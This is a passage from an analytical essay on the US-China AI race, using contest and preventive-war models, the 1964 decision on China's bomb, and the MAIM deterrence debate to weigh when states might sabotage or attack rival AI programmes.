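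This contradicts the hopeful view of delay because Armstrong and colleagues don't model time, so their teams can't use extra years to learn how to build AI more safely. Real developers could, but those in a close race and under attack would be tempted to spend the time catching up instead. Delay seems more likely to help if both sides have some other reason to be careful.

Sabotage would probably also increase enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.5, raising *e* from 0.6 to 1 lowers the leader's safety level from 83% to 50%.

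Sabotage may also affect the risk of disaster by encouraging secrecy. In this model, teams usually take fewer risks when they know less about one another. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is 42% if each knows both capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. A programme that hides from saboteurs could therefore make the race safer by this measure. But secrecy also makes agreements harder to verify, and a rival that knows little may assume the worst, which the model doesn't allow for.

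### Unequal budgets, defence and retaliation

Sabotage can favour the richer state when budgets are unequal. Suppose that, in the example with *k* = 3, one state has twice the other's budget and damage depends on the money spent on sabotage rather than the share of the budget. The richer state then spends 42% of its budget on sabotage, while the poorer one still spends a third. The richer state wins 75% of the time, compared with 67% if neither used sabotage.

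Evidence from sport suggests the opposite. Lower-ranked judo fighters used illegal blocking more often, and higher-ranked fighters suffered it more. One explanation in the literature is that weaker contestants gain less from ordinary effort, so they lose less by switching to sabotage. This could apply to China. If a shortage of chips means that extra money buys little progress, Beijing gives up little by spending it on sabotage. However, the United States may be able to do more damage per dollar, because China would need longer to replace lost hardware.

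Defence can help both sides. Chowdhury and Gürtler count spending on defence as a social cost of sabotage, since it produces nothing, and cite a 2005 survey in which American firms spent 8% to 24% of their IT budgets on data security. Suppose each state in the original example spends 10% of its budget on defences that cut *k* from 3 to 1.5. Sabotage then falls from 33% of each budget to about 12%, and both programmes run at 67% of full speed instead of 33%. If the defences brought *k* below about 1.1, neither state would sabotage the other.

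Each state would choose these defences even without an agreement. If only one adopts them and the other adjusts its sabotage in response, the defended state wins about 52% of the time. Security is therefore one of the few measures a government could take for selfish reasons that would still leave its rival better off, at least if both want faster progress.

The example leaves out the harm a state could suffer from retaliation. With *k* = 3, sabotage raises a state's chance of winning by about seven percentage points, whether or not the rival uses it too. If a state values winning 100 units more than losing, sabotage is worth about 7 units to it, and a larger expected loss from retaliation would deter the state. A small risk of nuclear war could easily be enough, unless leaders think losing the race would be nearly as bad as war.

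Laboratory experiments suggest that retaliation deters sabotage best when players know whom to blame. Amegashie describes one in which players sabotaged less when the experimenters revealed saboteurs' identities. In another, cited by Chowdhury and Gürtler, players could also retaliate against retaliation, and the destruction could escalate. The second experiment is closer to the situation of two great powers, since each could answer the other's retaliation.

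### Gains for powers outside the contest

If the United States damages China's AI programme, every other country with a programme gains on China without contributing to the sabotage. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) describes the same effect among lobbyists competing for a favour. A lobbyist who weakens one rival also helps all the others, whereas one who improves their own case keeps the whole benefit. Konrad therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, most attractive when there are few contestants. The possibility of sabotage may also increase the total that contestants spend.

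Adding a third power to the *k* = 3 example illustrates this. The third power progresses steadily and neither commits nor suffers sabotage. The two leaders know about this power and adjust their choices.

| Third power's progress, relative to one leader at full speed | Share each leader spends on sabotage | Speed of each leader | Third power's chance without sabotage | Third power's chance with sabotage |
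|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| One quarter | 20% | 50% | 11% | 20% |
| Equal | 7% | 77% | 33% | 39% |
| Double | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When the leaders sabotage each other, a third power a quarter the size of each nearly doubles its chance of winning. Its presence also leads them to sabotage each other less, because each knows that some of the benefit of damaging its rival will go to the third power. They stop altogether if the third power is strong enough.

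No third power is close to the United States or China now, so the restraining effect is probably weak. It could grow if another country, or a group of countries with a joint project, built a serious programme. Such a power would have less reason to mediate between the two leaders and could gain from a false accusation that set them against each other. America's allies could also benefit from American sabotage of China while the United States supplied the resources and took the risk. Outsiders gain only if the damage stays within the target country, so an attack on Taiwan's chip factories would not help them.

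With three or more contestants, saboteurs must also choose a target, and they usually pick the strongest. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that this can make contestants' chances of winning more equal in winner-take-all contests, while offering several prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants. A race for a decisive strategic advantage is winner-take-all, so the leader should expect most of the attacks. In experiments, players make less effort early on when a lead would make them a target. A leading state might instead hide how far ahead it is.

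### A model with chips, power and water

The *k* example treats an AI programme as a single quantity, but a real one needs several resources at once. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, describes two states that each build up their own AI resources and degrade the other's. The main resources are specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The model starts with a cabinet of 32 chips, groups cabinets into data centres, and adds up the data centres to get a country's total computing power.

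In the model, a country that adds chips needs more electricity and cooling water, and it has to invest before it can keep growing. Some resources take longer to expand than others, so a country may have plenty of chips but be unable to run them. Its progress tends to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as resources run short, unless it can obtain more from abroad. The rival can cause these shortages sooner through physical attacks, cyber operations, economic coercion or information campaigns that amplify local opposition to data centres.

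An attacker would therefore do best to hit whatever is scarcest. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing but only enough electricity for 60. Destroying chips worth 30 units wouldn't reduce its computing at first, because it couldn't power them anyway. Losing the electricity for 10 units would reduce its computing by 10 units straight away. The damage factor *k* depends on the target and changes as the victim builds capacity. China's scarcest resource is probably chips.

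Clancy and Naugle use Epoch AI's data to estimate the size of 11 AI data centres. The table shows four of them, with size given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Data centre | H100 equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capital cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 475,704 | 614 | 19.6 |
| Anthropic-Amazon Project Rainier, Indiana | 471,566 | 751 | 24.0 |
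| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 436,569 | 506 | 13.8 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,128 | 474 | 15.1 |

The three American sites in the table have 46% of the computing power of all 11, so a few successful strikes could do great damage. Alibaba's site, the only Chinese one among the 11, has about 6% of their combined computing power and gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as Microsoft's. These figures don't show China's share of world computing, because Clancy and Naugle excluded eight of Epoch AI's 19 projects for missing data. They also date from early 2026, and the industry is growing fast.

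The model maps how the resources affect one another but doesn't yet simulate them with numbers. It leaves out corrupted training data, tampered chip supplies, AI security and efficiency gains, all of which could change what sabotage achieves. It also doesn't weigh AI's use of water and electricity against other needs. Some of its numbers are guesses, such as the five frontier models it assumes a country needs to reach a new generation of AI.

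The most important gap for a government deciding how much to spend on sabotage is the lack of any estimate of how much damage a given effort would do. Clancy and Naugle plan a numerical version of their model that could test which resources matter most. To show whether slowing both countries would be good or bad, that version would also need to include the risk of an AI disaster, which is not a variable in the current model.

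## Preventive attack when power is shifting and evidence is poor

The contest models in the previous section hold each state's basic strength fixed. A government that expects its rival to pull far ahead has a further reason to attack, because its chances will be worse later. It may also have to decide on weak evidence, since it can't easily see what the rival is building.

### Why a rising state's promise isn't enough

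War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 0.2 worth of damage to each. Each expects 0.3 from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.3.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason and power to break it. A rising state can promise to keep dividing the prize evenly, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's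 account, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of conflict to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Such a shift can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything. These conflicts include disputes over sources of power, and AI chips are one such source. If China gave up chips in return for American concessions, it would be weaker the next time the two governments bargained, and Washington could then take the concessions back.

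### Attacking now or waiting

A simple calculation based on Fearon's argument shows when a declining state would attack. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability *p1* this year and *p2* in any later year. A war would settle who owns the prize for good and would cost the declining state *c* a year from then on. As before, *d* is the discount factor, here for one year. Attacking now is worth

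(*p1* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize. From next year on, the rival has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which may be nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d* × max(0, *p2* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, *p1* is 0.5 and *p2* is 0.1, attacking is worth 5 − 10*c*, which is better than waiting whenever *c* is below 0.4. At that limit, the total loss from the war equals four years of the whole prize.

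If *c* is 0.3, attacking is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1. The rival could prevent this war by giving up 0.4 of the prize every year, which would be worth 4 to the declining state. The rival would keep the other 0.6 and avoid a war that it has an even chance of losing. But from next year the declining state would gain nothing by fighting, so the rival would have no reason to keep giving up that share.

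A sudden shift in power is far more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.04 a year. The rival can then offer enough each year to make waiting worthwhile, and the declining state never attacks, however little damage war would do. An intelligence explosion would therefore be the most dangerous case. If AI spreads gradually through economies, the same change in power could happen without a war.

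### When an attack only buys time

The formula assumes that a successful attack has a permanent effect, but attacks on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. Suppose instead that a successful attack lets the attacker keep the prize for a limited number of years, after which the rival takes everything. The attack still succeeds half the time, and *p2* is now zero.

| Years that a successful attack gains | Highest total cost at which attacking beats waiting, in years of the whole prize |
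|---|---|
| 2 | Never worthwhile |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| Permanent | 4.0 |

An attack that gains two years isn't worth making, even if it takes no resources and does the attacker no harm. The attacker would give up one year's prize, which its rival would have conceded, for a 50% chance of two years' prizes.

A covert saboteur, by contrast, can accept this year's concession and still try to delay the shift. If the sabotage has an even chance of postponing the shift by a year, and the rival would be just as generous in the extra year, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A government that would never go to war for a two-year delay might therefore use sabotage to gain one.

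Sabotage could prevent a war if it turned a sudden shift in power into a gradual one. If it only delayed the shift by a year, the declining state would then face the same loss of power, and its rival's programme might be harder to find, as Iraq's nuclear programme was after the strike on Osirak.

### Acting on a doubtful alarm

These calculations assume that both governments can see the shift coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts that a state brings about by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building one. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the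 American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme to build nuclear weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. Two states have agreed not to build superintelligence. One of them watches the other's data centres, electricity use and researchers, and believes there is a 10% chance that the other is making a secret dash for it. Its intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 80% of real dashes, but also in 20% of cases where the other state is honest. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be as follows.

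| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret dash | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Promise kept | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Of the 260 alarms, 80 are real, so an alarm means a 31% chance of a dash. An attack pays if that chance is greater than

cost of the attack / (chance of success × loss averted).

Suppose the chance of a dash is 31%, an attack would succeed half the time, and success would avert a loss of 100. If attacking brings the government a loss of 20, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a dash is above 40%, so the government should hold back. If attacking brings a loss of 10, the threshold is 20% and the government should attack, even though 69% of such attacks would hit a state that had kept its word. Covert means that reduce the attacker's own losses therefore make mistakes more likely, because a government can justify using them on weaker evidence.

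Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every dash. If the agencies detected every dash but still raised false alarms 20% of the time, the chance of a dash after an alarm would rise only from 31% to 36%. If they still caught 80% of dashes but cut false alarms to 5%, it would rise to 64%. A second alarm from an independent source would also raise it to 64%, but would add much less if both agencies could have misread the same electricity data.

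The calculation also leaves out the harm of attacking an innocent state, which might respond by starting the programme its attacker feared. If this adds a loss of 10 whenever the target is innocent, the attack that had an expected loss of 10 now has one of about 17. That exceeds the expected benefit of about 15, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

A government that fears a catastrophic loss might ignore such considerations. If it puts the loss at 1,000, attacking at a cost of 10 is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dash is above 2%. The chance is 2.7% even without an alarm, so this government would attack regardless of what its agencies reported.

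The worked case fixes the chance of a dash at 10%, but a rival that expects an attack will dash less often. This leads to Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. Suppose the rival can adjust how often it dashes, and an attack after every alarm would be enough to deter it. It will then dash just often enough that its opponent does equally well by attacking or holding back after an alarm. With an attack cost of 20, the rival dashes 14% of the time, and 60% of attacks hit an honest state. With a cost of 10, it dashes only 6% of the time, but 80% of attacks hit an honest state. The lower cost deters more dashes, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

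AI is likely to produce many doubtful alarms. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same facts and each conclude that it was losing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more open race could be safer because each side would know where the other stood. Openness would reduce false alarms, but speed makes the shift in power more sudden and leaves less time to check an alarm, which could easily cancel that benefit.

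### What a lead in AI would be worth

Governments will probably disagree most about the loss an attack would avert. Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he uses North Korea to show how safe such a power is from a much richer rival. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on its army, its economy and its allies. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger arsenal hasn't given Washington any noticeable power to make the Kim regime disarm.

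Fearon compares major wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a conflict if it cares more about what is at stake. So even if AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's, the United States could not safely invade China.

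He also objects to assuming that superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

If Fearon is right, a government has less to gain from a preventive attack and more to lose. The weapons that would protect the United States or China from a more advanced rival also protect that rival's data centres now. If the loss from a dash is 15 instead of 100, an attack that succeeds half the time prevents an expected loss of 7.5. That is less than the 10 the government loses by attacking, so an attack leaves it worse off even when it is certain of a dash.

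Fearon allows that AGI could still matter in war. It could help a state take territory that its nuclear rival doesn't consider vital, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Efforts to protect nuclear forces from AGI could also set off a dangerous arms race. A state could also lose markets, allies and influence, none of which it could credibly defend with nuclear weapons. These losses would be serious, but much less so than conquest.

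Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, and he accepts that fear itself is dangerous. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Economic power could also shift permanently without any weapon. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The leader's advantage shrinks if rivals can copy the technology quickly enough, but when this feedback is stronger than the effect of copying, even a modest lead can grow into lasting dominance. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced both outcomes. In this model, lasting dominance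 could result from an intelligence explosion or from reinvested profits alone.

Sytsma finds that the follower gains much more by acting early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead is now 10 points and grows by 10% a year. An action that cuts the lead by 10 points now eliminates it. If the follower waits until the lead is 40, the same action leaves 30, and the leader regains the lost 10 points in about three years. Late action is least useful against an intelligence explosion, which is hard to stop once established. Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that people keep control of it, so a government can't use the model to estimate how likely lasting dominance is.

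An early attack is more likely to succeed, but it rests on weaker evidence. Suppose an early attack would succeed 80% of the time, but the chance that the rival is making a dash is only 5% before any alarm. A later attack would succeed 20% of the time, when that chance has risen to 30%. With the same alarms as before and a loss of 100, the expected benefit of attacking after an alarm is about 14 for the early attack and 13 for the later one. A government could therefore prefer to attack early, even though 83% of early attacks would hit an honest state, compared with 37% of later ones.

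### Who would be likelier to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, apply them to AGI and work through three scenarios. They judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

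The attack-or-wait formula suggests a reason for the difference. A state with a monopoly is strong when its rival starts to catch up. Suppose its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the same 0.4 drop as before. With *d* still at 0.9, it would attack at any *c* below 0.8, twice the earlier limit. A state with a monopoly also knows that AGI works, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess whether there will be one.

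Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what the United States might do if China reached AGI first. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can clearly observe AGI's arrival. A plan to attack when China was about to reach AGI would then have no clear trigger.

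Stokes describes options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to force. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missile and bomb attacks are the most dangerous option. He asks the government to consider them even before China has AGI. His formal recommendation is an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, though TechRadar's headline makes it sound like a call to bomb China. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, has called it reckless to strike data centres over how they might be used in future.

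Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI. If that reduced the loss from coming second from 100 to 30, an attack that carried a loss of 10 and had an even chance of success would be worthwhile only if the chance of a dash were above 67%. But he says that for decades American intelligence hasn't been organised to gather technological secrets, which would make it harder both to steal AGI and to know whether an attack was justified.

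### The decision not to attack China in 1964

The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, as China approached its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe it in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified documents. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes, sabotage and commando raids from Taiwan.

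Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack in an April 1964 study. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little, because American forces would remain vastly superior and China would have good reason to be cautious. He also argued that an attack might miss undiscovered sites and would at best delay the programme by a few years. In September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They kept open the option of attacking if the two countries went to war for another reason. China carried out its test on 16 October.

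American intelligence was worse than the president's advisers knew. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was producing it. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where production was further along than the analysts thought. An attack on Baotou could have started a war without stopping the test.

This precedent supports Burdette and Demelash's view that the risk of war is low. China couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1964, and the United States still didn't attack. China now has hundreds of warheads, so an attack would be far more dangerous. The Soviet Union also considered striking China's nuclear sites during their border conflict in 1969. A Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react, but Moscow didn't attack.

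However, American leaders in 1964 could reasonably expect to remain much stronger than China after its test. In the formula's terms, *p2* was close to *p1*. A government that expected AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would expect a much larger drop from *p1* to *p2*. It would also have less drastic options than bombing, and the 1964 decision is weaker evidence that leaders would refrain from covert sabotage.

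### What a leading state could do to reassure its rival

A leading state can reduce the risk of attack by convincing its rival that coming second would be tolerable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They argue that showing this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

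Washington could avert an attack by reassuring Beijing only partly. China might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying them gives a 6% chance of disaster. If Beijing rates the disaster as 1,000 units of harm and an attack as 20, and expects an attack to succeed half the time, attacking is better than waiting when the chance of disaster is above 4%. If Washington persuaded Beijing to lower the 40% to 20%, the chance of disaster would fall to 3%, and waiting would be better.

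But promises are weakest when the shift in power is large. A public promise can constrain a government because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Suppose a government would lose 5 from that damage and gain 50 from dominance. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it had the advantage, so Beijing would learn nothing from the promise. As Patell and Guest note, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Other countries might no longer have the power to punish the United States.

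Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely favours restraint may be followed by one who doesn't, or may be swayed by the prospect of dominance. A 5% chance each year of American policy turning aggressive would mean a 40% chance of it happening within ten years. If China expects to catch up, though, American restraint may only have to last until then.

Patell and Guest therefore also look for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its advantage. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how a model behaves, using hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities, and changing who in government can use powerful AI and how. These measures would be more convincing than a speech, but Beijing would need to verify that they applied to the systems the American military actually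 used and that nobody could secretly remove them. Patell and Guest accept that if China were certain of an American advantage and of American aggression, such measures probably wouldn't reassure it completely.

Private ownership of American AI may not reassure Beijing much either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players at the board game Go. They consistently treated the company's achievement as a sign of American state power.

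A leader can also protect itself by making an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI sector more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. In the false-alarm example, suppose resilience cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 20%. An attack costing 10 would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a dash were above 50%, so an alarm implying a 31% chance would no longer justify it. Resilience would have this effect even if Beijing didn't trust Washington. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience combined with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to MAIM's threats of attack.

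Resilience can conflict with reassurance, as Karl Mueller explains in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A rival may feel safer if it could still damage the leader's AI programme in response to aggression, and protecting the programme removes that ability. Sharing technology could make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Access to American AI services could work this way, because Washington could withdraw it if China attacked. Beijing would need similar leverage to feel secure about American behaviour.

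Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. The government would lose nothing by following this advice, but AI companies have a strong incentive to make dramatic claims, which attract investment. Donald Trump has done the opposite. Rendall and colleagues report that he has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

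## The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

If leaders believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, each side has a strong reason to stop the other. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to turn that danger into restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no state will try to dominate the others through AI if it expects them to sabotage the attempt. Their reasoning runs as follows:

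1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival could control it.
2. The threatened state could see the project coming.
3. It could stop the project.
4. It would do so rather than wait.
5. Because every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers are already in this position, and they also recommend it. These are separate claims, because sabotage could be likely without making anyone safer. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, later answered the proposal's critics.

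### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment. A state that destroys its enemy's cities expects to lose its own, because the enemy can still fire back. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance expects to lose its AI project before finishing it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this preemption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. "Prevention" is more exact, since the target doesn't have to be about to attack anyone.

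This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, name seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including that the victim knows who attacked it and can still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither of these, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right about the decision to start, but after an attack, a victim that can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country.

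The comparison with Iran only weakly supports the claim that the threat of sabotage deters. Iran kept enriching uranium for years under the threat of attack, even though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened state to begin with mild measures and move to harsher ones if its rival carries on. Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels.

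| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's staff, communications and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Visible cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

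They list theft of weights alongside covert sabotage, although theft leaves the owner's model working. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, gives as a reason that theft narrows the gap in ability between two states, which a threatened state fears.

The escalation ladder is safer if both sides understand it the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that the victim of a limited cyberattack doesn't mistake it for the start of a war. They want states to develop more ways of disabling a project by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. They also want tighter controls on chip smuggling, because terrorists and reckless regimes may not respond to threats.

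A government could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it tell an attempt at superintelligence from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting by examining a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complied with the rules, though Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is speculative.

Hendrycks and colleagues' most unusual request is that states leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. Burying a data centre could alarm a rival just as building a missile shield could. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want more capable AI to accept inspections, because these would make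 sabotage less likely.

### The danger of coming second

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival lost control, everyone would be at risk, including the rival's allies. If the rival kept control, it could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. These might include sensors that reveal every nuclear submarine or a missile defence that blocks retaliation.

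They expect the sudden jump in power to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this made research ten times faster, a developer that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before the rival began. Hendrycks and Khoja use this possibility to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that a state could gain a decisive lead when China is only about six months behind.

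Wildeford and Delaney also point out that China could steal the finished model and, like Fearon, they expect nuclear powers to keep enough weapons to retaliate. But deterrence depends on what China expects. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates MAIM as three claims and gives his own probability for each. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

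The fear of losing control is the stronger part of the argument, because China's nuclear weapons would not protect it from an American AI system that nobody controlled. But only a government that takes the danger seriously would act on this fear, and it would have the same reason to restrain its own programme.

### Seeing the project

A threatened state has to notice a dangerous project early enough to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the United States or China could do this reliably. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than American companies used for theirs. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised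 them.

There are also many developers to watch, at least a dozen in the United States, and some work across several sites. A state that fears sabotage has a good reason to spread false reports that it is behind. Spying can cause conflict too, because access that lets a spy measure a rival's progress may also let the spy steal its secrets. Monitoring is probably easier for Beijing than for Washington, since American companies' security is weak. Chinese developers release many of their models openly but are harder to infiltrate.

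The DeepSeek surprise is weaker evidence than it looks. It showed how cheaply a company could match existing models, whereas an intelligence recursion, with thousands of AIs doing research at once, would need many chips. The speed of a recursion is a more serious problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that it could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

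Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would misread each other even without MAIM, and that MAIM gives them a reason to allow inspections. This is partly right, but a doctrine that encourages governments to act on suspicion turns more of their mistakes into attacks, and when secret projects are rare, most alarms can be false.

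### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would struggle to expand it, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years.

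Wildeford and Delaney reply that such attacks are theoretical and might fail. A developer could also rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. In another early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND assessed MAIM and its implications for policy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the argument that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

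The number of sites an attacker must hit depends on its aim. A frontier training run uses only a few very large sites, so damaging them might interrupt it. Preventing the developer from starting again elsewhere would take much more sabotage, carried out repeatedly. Sabotage of nuclear programmes mostly delayed them, so MAIM would probably delay AI development rather than stop it permanently. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is possible at all, since each side would repair the weaknesses its rival had used.

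### Carrying out the threat

Governments would probably take the lowest steps on the ladder without much hesitation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and that military cyber commands exist to prepare attacks on it. Governments would have more reason to hesitate before an open attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

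According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. International law currently gives their argument little support because it rarely permits preventive attacks, but they expect attitudes to change, as they did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, nuclear deterrence became accepted only after the destruction of two cities had shown what the weapons could do.

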